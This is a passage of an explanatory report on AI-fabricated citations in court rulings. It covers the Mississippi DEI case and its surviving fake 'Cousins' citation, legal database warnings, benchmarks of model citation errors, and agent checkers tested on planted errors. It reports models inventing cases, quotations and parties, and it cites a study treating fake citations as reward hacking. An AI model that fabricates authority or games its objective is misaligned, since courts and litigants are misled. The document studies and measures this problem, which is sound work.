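Grassley and Neals also disagreed about whether the public should be able to see the faulty version. Neals wrote that he removed it so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would rely on it. Grassley asked him to restore it to keep the history of the case transparent. A copy stamped "withdrawn" on every page would have met both concerns. Without one, a researcher checking whether the errors spread has to know that the text is attached to a lawyer's letter.

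### No known case of a court relying on one

The judges' letters, Grassley's inquiry and the press coverage of CorMedix do not identify a later ruling in which a court relied on a decision containing AI-made errors. The Outlook citation came closest, but it failed. The lack of a known example is weak evidence that such reliance has not happened, because almost nobody is in a position to notice it.

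No federal body keeps a list of faulty AI-assisted rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* reports that the Administrative Office of the US Courts told Senator Grassley it knew of AI incidents in court filings "anecdotally" and did not systematically track them nationally. Even with a list of faulty rulings, it would be hard to show that AI caused the errors. The public learned about the intern only because an anonymous source spoke to Reuters and Grassley asked.

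Judges can also rely on an opinion without leaving a trace. Suppose a judge had read the June opinion, accepted its account of *Dang*, and cited *Dang* directly in a later ruling. A citator would show no link between that ruling and CorMedix and no warning, and the mistake would look like the second judge's own. A judge might also find the opinion persuasive and never cite it.

Invented quotations are easier to trace than misstated outcomes. A researcher could search later rulings and briefs for the phrase "classic evidence of scienter" attributed to *Dang*, though this would miss paraphrases. A match would be good evidence of copying but not proof, because a model might give the same false quotation to two people who asked similar questions.

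Appeals are unlikely to expose many of these errors either. A company that fails to get a lawsuit dismissed usually cannot appeal until the case ends, and most securities class actions that survive that stage settle first. The Volokh Conspiracy post advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, which is good advice and cheaper than an appeal. But if the Outlook judge had relied on CorMedix in good faith, the losing side would also have needed to check the authorities CorMedix cited.

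## The Mississippi case: a false citation that survived correction

On July 23, 2025, the day Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, federal judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced his error-filled order with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent case. Two reporters pointed this out five days later, but the citation stayed. No court ruled on it until October 22, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, decided *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (No. 25-60496) and took the case away from Wingate.

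### The restraining order of July 20

The lawsuit challenges House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. Among other things, the law forbids them to require diversity training or to run courses and offices that promote certain ideas about race, sex and gender. Schools that don't comply can lose state money. Teachers, students and parents sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague to follow and violated the First Amendment. With the school year approaching, they asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts a few weeks while the judge prepares a full hearing.

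Wingate granted it on July 20. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors the appeals court found in the order. The order named 11 people and organizations as plaintiffs, though none had ever been parties to the case. It named two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them, and it claimed without evidence that three institutions had already canceled DEI programs because of the law. It also cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist."

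The order also attributed four quoted phrases to House Bill 1193 that do not appear in it. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists them: "race or sex stereotyping," "race or sex scapegoating," "critical race theory" and "institutional bias." The first two are defined terms in President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training, and several states later passed laws with similar wording. A model trained on those texts could easily have attributed their common vocabulary to the Mississippi law.

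Most of these errors concern the case itself, whereas the errors in California and New Jersey were in descriptions of other cases. A citation checker would not have caught them, because it looks up legal authorities, not plaintiffs or witnesses. The state's lawyers could hardly miss them, because they knew who had sued their clients and had the statute in front of them.

### A correction that followed the complaint

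On July 22 the state asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rulings on AI, quotes the motion's list of problems. The list covers the wrong parties, unsupported allegations, phrases that are not in the statute, and the four missing declarations, but does not mention a nonexistent case.

The court replaced the original order on the public docket with a corrected one. In a notice to the lawyers, it attributed the change to "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations." The replacement is stamped as filed on July 20, although Wingate signed it on July 22 and the court filed it on July 23. The replacement was noted in the docket entry, but someone who received only the document would think it was the order the judge issued on July 20.

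The surviving false citation was to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states. On July 28, Vance and Bose reported in Mississippi Today that they had searched for the case and that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong (*AI ruling?*, 2025). Two days later, The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) spread the news nationally. It gives the full citation, 503 F.2d 422, and reports that no case seems to exist under that name or at that page.

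The name is believable because the Norfolk school board did fight desegregation cases in the Fourth Circuit, such as *Brewer v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (1968). A Fourth Circuit decision is only persuasive authority in Mississippi, so neither side had much to gain by arguing about it.

The simplest explanation for the false citation's survival is that the judge's staff fixed the errors on the state's list and did not recheck the rest of the order. People usually correct documents this way, and it works when the errors are isolated slips, but not when the source of the draft is unreliable, because each error is then a reason to expect others. An order with four missing witnesses needed a full check, starting with every case it cited.

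In *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*, Vance and Bose (2025) describe the state's second motion, which asked Wingate to explain the errors and restore the original order to the docket. He refused on August 1. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on Rule 60(a), which lets federal judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and noted that neither side had asked him to change or lift the restraining order.

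Judges normally use that rule to fix errors such as a wrong date or a miscalculated sum, where the written order doesn't match what the judge meant. It is a poor fit for invented evidence. Wingate later wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning or in the result. That fairly describes how the mistakes happened, but it leaves out how serious they were.

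### From the restraining order into the injunction

Wingate heard evidence on August 5 and 6. On August 18 he replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement until the case ends. His 22-page order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (S.D. Miss. 2025), does not mention *Cousins*. But it "generally incorporates by reference" the discussion and analysis in the restraining order, and it refers readers to that order for the finding that the plaintiffs were entitled to sue.

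The reasoning that contained the false citation thus became part of the basis for a longer-lasting order, a small example of lock-in. Before August 18, deleting *Cousins* would have meant editing an emergency order that was about to expire. Afterward, a flaw in the restraining order was also a flaw in the injunction, which applied to every public school and university in the state and was already on its way to an appeals court.

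The false citation stood for 15 months, from July 20, 2025 to October 22, 2026. Eight days in, a newspaper reported that the case could not be found. The article ran three weeks before Wingate issued the injunction, and the reporters had repeatedly sent him questions about the order.

### The judge's explanation covers only the first order

In October 2025, after Senator Grassley's inquiry, Wingate (2025) explained the error to the administrative office of the federal courts. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from web pages, to summarize public information on the docket. Someone then filed the draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks. Wingate wrote that he had dealt with the clerk's conduct. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version.

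This explanation is close to Neals's account of the CorMedix opinion. It plausibly accounts for the July 20 order, but not for the corrected order, which Wingate's staff prepared and he signed after the state had warned them. Either the corrected order skipped the checks too, or the checks missed an invented case. Wingate did not say which, and his letter does not mention *Cousins*, though the newspaper had questioned it almost three months earlier. Summarizing a docket also doesn't readily explain a fictitious Fourth Circuit decision. The clerk may also have asked Perplexity for legal authority, or the tool may have added some without being asked.

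The printing rule is a good one because nobody can print a case that does not exist. Wingate wrote that he introduced the new measures "immediately" but gave no date. If they were in place by August 18, they did not prevent errors in the injunction, which dates *Jackson Women's Health Organization v. Currier*, a 2014 decision, to 1998 and gives two different page references for *Kennedy v. Bremerton* in the same passage. Both cases are real, and people made such slips long before AI, but a clerk holding the printed opinions should have caught them.

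### What the Fifth Circuit blamed on fabrication

The appeals court heard arguments on August 31, 2026. Ten days earlier, its clerk had told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether the case should go to another judge (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the outcome, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

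Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, conceded that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. He also argued, according to the Mississippi newspaper Star Herald, that Wingate had made his decision before the AI draft existed. That may well be true. Wingate had held a hearing on the request in June, and three witnesses testified in August before he granted the injunction, while the state called none. But McDuff's argument would have been much stronger if the injunction had given its own reasons, because appeals courts review the reasons a judge gives, and Wingate had adopted those in the restraining order.

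Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. They vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to assign a new judge. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors."

The opinion objects to the fabricated parties, facts, quotations and witnesses in the July 20 order, and to the fabricated *Cousins* citation in the corrected one. The majority also held that Wingate had misread real Supreme Court decisions, probably including *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). *Moody* deals with facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in general and not just when officials apply it to a particular person. Under *Moody*, a court considering such a claim under the First Amendment has to work out everything the law covers, decide which of those uses are unconstitutional, and strike the law down only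 if they substantially outweigh the legitimate ones.

Wingate did not do this in full. He accepted the plaintiffs' examples of threatened books, courses and student groups, and their statement that they could think of no constitutional uses. He faulted the state for not proving otherwise. At oral argument, the state contended that he had ignored the required analysis.

Wingate's use of *Trump v. CASA* (2025) is also open to attack. The Supreme Court held in that case that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need. Wingate cited it while declaring that injunctions of this kind "should be all-or-nothing renditions." He did argue that only a statewide order would protect these plaintiffs, partly because students learn from classmates who had not sued.

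If the majority read the precedents correctly, the misreadings were probably enough to overturn the injunction even without the fabrication. The fabrication matters more for the reassignment, a power the Fifth Circuit calls extraordinary and rarely uses. The court has two tests for reassignment. Under one, it mainly considers whether the judge would find it hard to set aside views already expressed and whether reassignment is needed to preserve the appearance of justice. Under the other, it considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both.

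Smith blurred the two complaints when he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda." Wingate admitted to AI use in the July draft, but nobody has shown that a model produced the injunction's reading of *Moody*. Smith also accused Wingate of carelessness, and the reported errors are good evidence of that. They are weak evidence that he bent the law on purpose to serve a policy agenda, because AI could have caused one-sided errors here as easily as in the CorMedix opinion.

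In a three-sentence concurrence, Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph of the opinion, which vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment. She added that the new judge should make sure that teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The outcome was therefore unanimous, but only two of the three judges supported the harsh language and the legal analysis. Her vote is evidence that a judge could decline to endorse the majority's criticism and still think the case needed a different judge.

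### A new judge and no sanction

The Fifth Circuit spent ten pages explaining how the next judge should read House Bill 1193, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the court said the law does not cover scholarly work or student groups, and that fears of a ban on discussing Martin Luther King Jr. or *Of Mice and Men* were mistaken. The plaintiffs lost their injunction but gained some protection from this narrow reading.

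The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers said the law would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court refused. News coverage since then has not mentioned a petition or named the new judge. If the plaintiffs did not ask for a rehearing, the state can probably enforce the law already.

The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate, but appeals panels do not normally fine judges. They can reverse a judge or remove one from a case, and complaints about a federal judge's conduct go through a separate process. Still, courts treat everyone else very differently. On October 22, 2025, the day after Wingate signed his letter, another judge in the same district penalized a man who was representing himself. According to Ropes & Gray's summary of *University Mall v. Okorie*, the judge barred him from filing new federal cases in the Fifth Circuit's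 three states, or state cases in Mississippi or Texas, without a judge's permission. Invented citations were one of several reasons for the ban.

Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, predicted in July 2025 that the public would probably never learn what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it." A senator got the explanation first, and the Fifth Circuit relied on that explanation.

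### The copy the state kept

Appeals judges work from the record, the documents filed in the trial court. After July 23 the public could no longer open the original order. The state's lawyers expected the dispute to reach the Fifth Circuit and told Wingate that the appeals court would need a complete record. They filed a motion asking him to restore the original order and attached their own copy of it. He denied the motion, but the copy stayed in the file.

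Smith wrote in a footnote that the panel was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have the original. That slightly overstates the danger, because Wingate confirmed in his letter that the clerk's office keeps a copy, which the panel could presumably have requested. But the judges would have needed to know the original was worth requesting, and the notice describing "clerical errors" gave little hint of that.

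The copy also made the *Cousins* citation more suspicious. In the corrected order alone, one untraceable case looks like a typing error, a possibility Vance and Bose allowed for when they first reported it. But next to an order with imaginary witnesses, it looks like a remnant of a largely unreliable draft, and the judges had reason to wonder what other errors had survived.

Like Neals, Wingate removed the original order to keep anyone from citing it. Had he put it back as a superseded order, as the state asked, readers would have known not to rely on it. The corrected order carries no such warning, and readers have more reason to trust it because a judge has supposedly fixed it. The corrected order had expired long before the appeal, and the Fifth Circuit vacated only the injunction. Unless someone has since amended the corrected order, anyone who opens it will still find *Cousins* in it,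 stamped July 20, 2025.

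## How legal databases and citation checkers handle fabricated cases

A lawyer who opens the corrected Mississippi order in a commercial database depends on the publisher to note that *Cousins* does not exist. Publishers first had to handle a nonexistent case inside a genuine opinion after a federal judge in New York decided *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023.

Roberto Mata sued Avianca over a knee injury he blamed on a metal serving cart. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the Eleventh Circuit. Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies of the decisions, and the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He discussed the fake cases by name in his opinion and attached *Varghese* as an appendix, with a watermark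 telling readers not to cite it.

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a post by a librarian who spent that evening refreshing Westlaw and Lexis, both services loaded the full text of *Varghese* along with the opinion and turned its citations to other fake cases into links. Within a few days they had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, which readers can view but can't search or copy as text.

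By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one had cited *Varghese*. The Fifth Circuit used it in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) as an example of the danger while disciplining a lawyer. This is mildly reassuring, because Frohock's *Ghosts at the Gate* argues that invented cases could gain respect through repetition. It compares them to Agloe, a fictitious town that mapmakers put in New York State to catch copiers and that later became a real place. But *Varghese* is the most famous fake case in American law and carries a watermark, so an obscure fake that nobody has labeled would be a better test.

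### Warnings at the top of the page

Westlaw and Lexis now leave false citations in an opinion but remove their links and put a warning at the top. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of AI errors in court, reproduces the note on the 2025 decision *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*. According to the note, the invalid citations "have been preserved as written since they are part of the official record."

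That seems the right policy. A publisher that deleted a judge's words would no longer be supplying the ruling.

Both services have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same volume and page, so a reader who clicked the link might take the citation for a typing error. In June 2026, Lexis began to introduce a system intended to stop these links, along with a new warning, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the problem is an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, an invented quotation, or an invented holding.

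According to Westlaw's current note, the citations probably came from AI tools "used by a party or counsel" and "are not attributable to the Court." That is accurate for *Mata*, but it would be false for the corrected Mississippi order or the trial court's order in *Payne*, because in both a judge signed the bad citations as the court's own. Lexis's wording avoids this problem by not assigning blame.

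A more serious weakness is that somebody has to notice the fake before a warning can be added. In most of the opinions with warnings, a judge is criticizing someone for citing fake cases, so few readers would mistake those cases for real. The opinions that could mislead people, such as CorMedix in its first three weeks, look like any others.

### What a citator catches

Lexis runs a citator called Shepard's, and Westlaw runs one called KeyCite. When a court issues an opinion, the company's software picks out the cases the opinion cites and matches each one to an entry in the database, usually by volume and page. The company then labels how the new opinion treats each older case, such as following it, distinguishing it (explaining why it does not apply to these facts), criticizing it or overruling it. These labels accumulate under the older case, and a colored symbol sums them up.

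A citator records what courts have done with a case, not what a lawyer's draft claims the case decided. It is therefore good at exposing only one of the three kinds of error, the fabricated citation, and only when the case itself is invented. Looking up *Twigg* by name or page would probably have exposed the fabrication. A citator would not flag an invented quotation from a real case.

Citation checkers can also miss real cases cited for something they do not support. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case "survives a KeyCite search," and that a quick skim may show it concerns a related area of law.

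Citation checkers also miss most weak reasoning, but a citator can help a reader find a contrary precedent that a draft leaves out. If that precedent cites any case in the draft, it will appear in the citator's list of later citations to that case. The reader still has to search the list, which may run to thousands of entries for a well-known case.

People without a subscription have fewer options. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, lets anyone look up a citation but does not show whether the case is still good law. A failed search there is weak evidence that a case is fabricated. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener did not recognize 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers.

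Canada does better with its free database, CanLII, which covers courts across the country. A tribunal there could reasonably write that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII." But Princeton CITP notes that CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so free citation-checking software cannot use it.

### How often models get authority wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* tested whether newer models make fewer mistakes by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, each of which had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the requests by working backward from real filings that contained fake citations. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page. They did not count real cases that were misstated, so the results are a minimum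 for the number of errors.

The GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a difference too large to be due to chance. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases are harder to remember and to check, but they can't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the most varied cases and made the fewest errors.

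Those models are now a year or more old, and the newer evidence is mixed. Gubailovsky (2026), writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports a Stanford finding, not specific to law, that the newest models almost never invent references to nonexistent works. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a November study, found that 17.87% of legal citations were fabricated when the prompt did not mention citations. That figure pools finished models with raw versions from earlier in training, which few lawyers would use. It also counts citations the researchers couldn't check as if they were real. Across all kinds of prompts, the researchers confirmed only 59% of 16,263 legal citations and could not check 9%, which implies that about 31% were fabricated.

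Invented citations may also be a smaller problem than real ones that don't support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 citations to legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% were to provisions that did not exist, but 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim, so checking only that each provision existed would have missed nearly all of the errors. Accuracy ranged from 23.1% for a Nemotron model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4.

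Models do worst when they have to supply a case from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well 21 models could recover case citations without a search tool. The best scored below 7 out of 100, and on the tasks that most depended on finding the right case, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but wrong answer more than 94% of the time. This is a harder test than ordinary legal research, where a model can usually search, but it resembles asking a chatbot for a supporting case with search turned off.

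The most useful test of late-2026 models measures what they do when the right authority is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, started from 5,314 passages in which a court cites a case and summarizes its holding in parentheses. The model sees each passage without the summary and has to choose the right summary from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar holding from another case and added the option "none of these," which was then correct.

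Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong holding in 37.8% of those passages, GPT-6 Luna in 67.1%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, in 85.6%. These are their makers' small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so the strongest models would probably do better. But many people without lawyers use inexpensive models, and a lawyer with a weak argument is often in this position, looking for a case that does not exist.

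Demir also tested "decision models," which return a probability for each option and write no text. When Gemini's answer was accepted only if one of these models agreed, its wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That seems a good trade for a court, since an unnecessary lookup takes minutes and removing a wrong authority from a signed order can require an appeal.

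The most often quoted estimate is that tools sold to lawyers give false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. It comes from a Stanford test of 2024 products, which the companies have since changed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the current versions, so the evidence about them is anecdotal.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis produced reasonable-sounding text that often cited cases for points the cases did not support. In an April 2026 decision involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit remarked that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers," as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. These reports show that such errors still happen but do not measure how often.

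### Testing the checkers with planted errors

Models that make these mistakes might also help catch them. The Princeton researchers tested this with LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false in some way. The set includes 1,000 excerpts from briefs, and the researchers planted errors of five types in half of them. The other 300 are model-written statements, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw, finding only 42 correct.

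The strongest results came from agents, which are models that can take a series of steps on their own. Each agent had up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, open and search the opinions, search the web, and record which citations it had confirmed. The table shows the share of planted errors that three of these agents found in the 390 test excerpts. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Opus 4.8. The other two were models running in the researchers' software.

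| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated case | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **Share of all flags that were correct** | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

The last row matters as much as the others because a clerk who keeps checking flags and finding nothing wrong will eventually stop looking. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Errors would be much rarer in careful briefs than in this test, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

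Many false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as fake, apparently treating a failed lookup as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others through different searches, for example by finding another court's opinion that cited the same case. Page numbers are often missing too, because official pagination often comes from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

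The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are less impressive than they look. The researchers made these citations by combining random numbers with law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th," which many lawyers would spot without a computer. Real-world fabrications are more convincing. The citation for *Cousins*, for example, used a genuine series of law reports and a real volume. The second row is a better guide to such cases, and GPT-5 did just as well there.

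The quotation test may be harder than catching real errors, because its altered quotations differ from the originals by only a word or two, whereas the quotations in the CorMedix opinion did not appear in the cited cases at all.

Scale could be a bigger obstacle. The typical excerpt had two citations, and GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average to check an excerpt. The longest brief collected had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. GPT-5 hit the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, partly because it kept repeating lookups that had already failed. Newer models would presumably waste fewer steps, and a court could allow more steps.

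The agents found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made before AI drafting was common. One brief cited volume 216 instead of volume 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the court wrote "jurisdiction of all."

A tool like this would be well worth running on every proposed order before a judge signs it. Even a simple lookup would have raised questions about *Twigg* and *Cousins*, and an agent that read *Dang* would have had a fair chance of noticing that the shareholders lost. The tool would still have missed the precedent left out of the *Henry County* order and the untraceable witnesses in Mississippi.

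### What the Charlotin database counts

Most figures for how often fake citations reach court come from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 decisions on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin says the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to cover every fake citation. It includes decisions that ended in only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

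The number of decisions has fallen recently. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November, and largely credits better models. That fits the Stanford finding about newer models, but the counts for older periods keep growing as Charlotin finds more decisions. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712. By October 2026, Demir counted 939 from before 2026. Some of the extra 227 were decided after the article came out, but probably not all. The drop of about 19% from the first quarter to the third could also shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions.

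The kind of error is changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. Of the 2,203 entries Demir examined, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. These errors take longer to find, so a fall in the total could partly reflect courts missing more of them.

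The database can only include errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about, and nobody knows what share of all such errors that is. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered," and the 2,334 decisions recorded worldwide in three and a half years are few compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts alone in 2025.

The counts also differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US decisions, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw had put one on 797. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law center, checked 117 of Charlotin's US entries recorded as involving lawyers and removed one duplicate and two that involved people representing themselves. That error rate, under 3%, is respectable for a database run by one person.

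Nobody seems to have published an exact count of entries about judges' own rulings, but the number must be small. Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 2026 and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 concerned people without lawyers and 587 involved a lawyer. The remaining 20 or so cover expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. The lawyer entries probably include a few more rulings, because some list both a lawyer and a judge. *H. C. v. Contreras*, for example, is marked "Lawyer, Judge," and the appeals court reversed the judgment. Charlotin also lists a Colombian order with two false quotations. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed the order in November 2025.

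Perhaps 1% of the US entries concern a judge's ruling, but judges' share of the errors may be higher because fake citations in rulings are less likely to be recorded. The opposing lawyer and the judge both look for fake citations in a brief, and the judge can write about one the same month. A fake citation in a ruling usually comes to light only if someone appeals and the appeals court is willing to mention it.

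National Magazine, published by the Canadian Bar Association, describes a Quebec Superior Court decision whose reasons appear to cite fictitious cases. La Presse reported on the decision in March 2026, and nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

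## Which precedents judges cite: network studies and the Wikipedia experiment

Many points of law are supported by several genuine precedents. A citation checker can confirm that a case is real and perhaps that it supports the point, but it does not show why the judge chose that case over others that would have served equally well. If judges, clerks and lawyers find their authorities through the same few tools, the mix of cited cases could shift even if every citation is accurate. Researchers were studying how judges choose precedents long before language models could draft a ruling. Some mapped which decisions cite which, and one group ran an experiment on the Irish courts.

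### Hub and authority scores

A citation network represents each decision as a point, with an arrow to every earlier decision it cites. The simplest measure of a case's importance is the number of arrows pointing to it, but this count gives a citation from a leading opinion the same weight as one from an obscure opinion.

Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, got around this with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had devised for ranking web pages. Each case receives two scores. It has a high authority score if good hubs cite it, and a high hub score if it cites strong authorities. Roughly speaking, a strong authority is a ruling that well-researched opinions rely on, and a good hub is an opinion that relies on the right rulings. If $x_i$ is the authority score of case $i$ and $y_i$ is its hub score, then

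$$x_i = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j \text{ cites } i} y_j \qquad\qquad y_i = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i \text{ cites } j} x_j$$

where $c$ is a constant that keeps the numbers from growing without limit.

The definition is circular, since each score depends on the other, but a computer can solve it by starting with a guess and repeating the sums. Fowler and colleagues illustrate the scores with five US Supreme Court decisions on abortion, each of which cites all the earlier ones. Start by giving every case a hub score of 1. The authority scores, from oldest case to newest, are then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding up the authority scores of the cases that each opinion cites gives new hub scores of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and those give new authority scores of 30, 26, 19, 10 and 0. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, these are already within 0.01 of the final answer:

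| Case | Cited by how many of the other four | Authority score | Hub score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe v. Wade* (1973) | 4 | 0.66 | 0 |
| *Akron* (1983) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *Thornburgh* (1986) | 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| *Webster* (1989) | 1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

*Casey* has no authority here only because it is the newest of the five. In the full network, it ranks above about 97% of Supreme Court decisions. Any very recent ruling has the same problem, because nobody has had time to cite it.

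The full network contained the 26,681 majority opinions that the Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005, with citations taken from Shepard's. Later majority opinions had cited half of them five times or fewer, and the most cited had 355 citations. To test the scores, the researchers used each year's values to predict the next year's citations. An increase of one standard deviation in authority score raised the chance that the Supreme Court would cite a case by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for the same increase in the plain citation count. The scores also predicted state court citations better. For the federal appeals courts, the plain count was the better predictor, raising the chance of citation by 39.9%, compared with 24.6% for the authority score.

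Unlike citation counts, authority scores can fall. *Dennis* (1951) and *Barenblatt* (1959), two Cold War rulings against people with alleged Communist ties, began to lose authority around 1973, largely because the opinions that cited them were losing importance. The subjects of the top-ranked cases also change. In 1955, a main issue in 19 of the top 20 authorities was Congress's power over interstate commerce, but in 2005 most of the top 20 concerned the First Amendment.

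Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, found that cases with high scores were much more likely to appear on experts' lists of landmark decisions. The scores also predicted which cases experts would add later, although the method does not use the content of the opinions.

"Authority" is a misleading name in one respect, because Fowler and Jeon count every citation, including those in which the Court disagrees with the earlier case. For example, they consider *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, more important than *Crain v. United States*, a little-known decision of the same year, although the Court has overruled both. A high score means that judges keep having to deal with a case, whether or not it is good law. This matters for software as well as for historians, because some legal search tools use citation networks, including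 Justeus, which Harašta, Novotná and Šavelka (2020) mention in *Citation Data of Czech Apex Courts*.

### Popularity or copying

In nearly every citation network that researchers have mapped, a few cases receive far more citations than the rest. There are two common explanations. The first is that lawyers and judges cite the cases they know, and each citation makes a case better known. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, or "rich get richer." The second is that judges read a relevant opinion and copy some of its citations.

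*On the formation of structure in growing networks* (Moriano and Finke, 2013) presents a mathematical model of copying and compares it with the Supreme Court data. In the model, each new opinion cites six earlier ones chosen at random. For each of the six, there is a 43% chance that the new opinion also cites one of the cases cited in it. Although judges in the model pay no attention to how famous a case is, the model's distribution of citations matched the real one with a correlation of 0.99.

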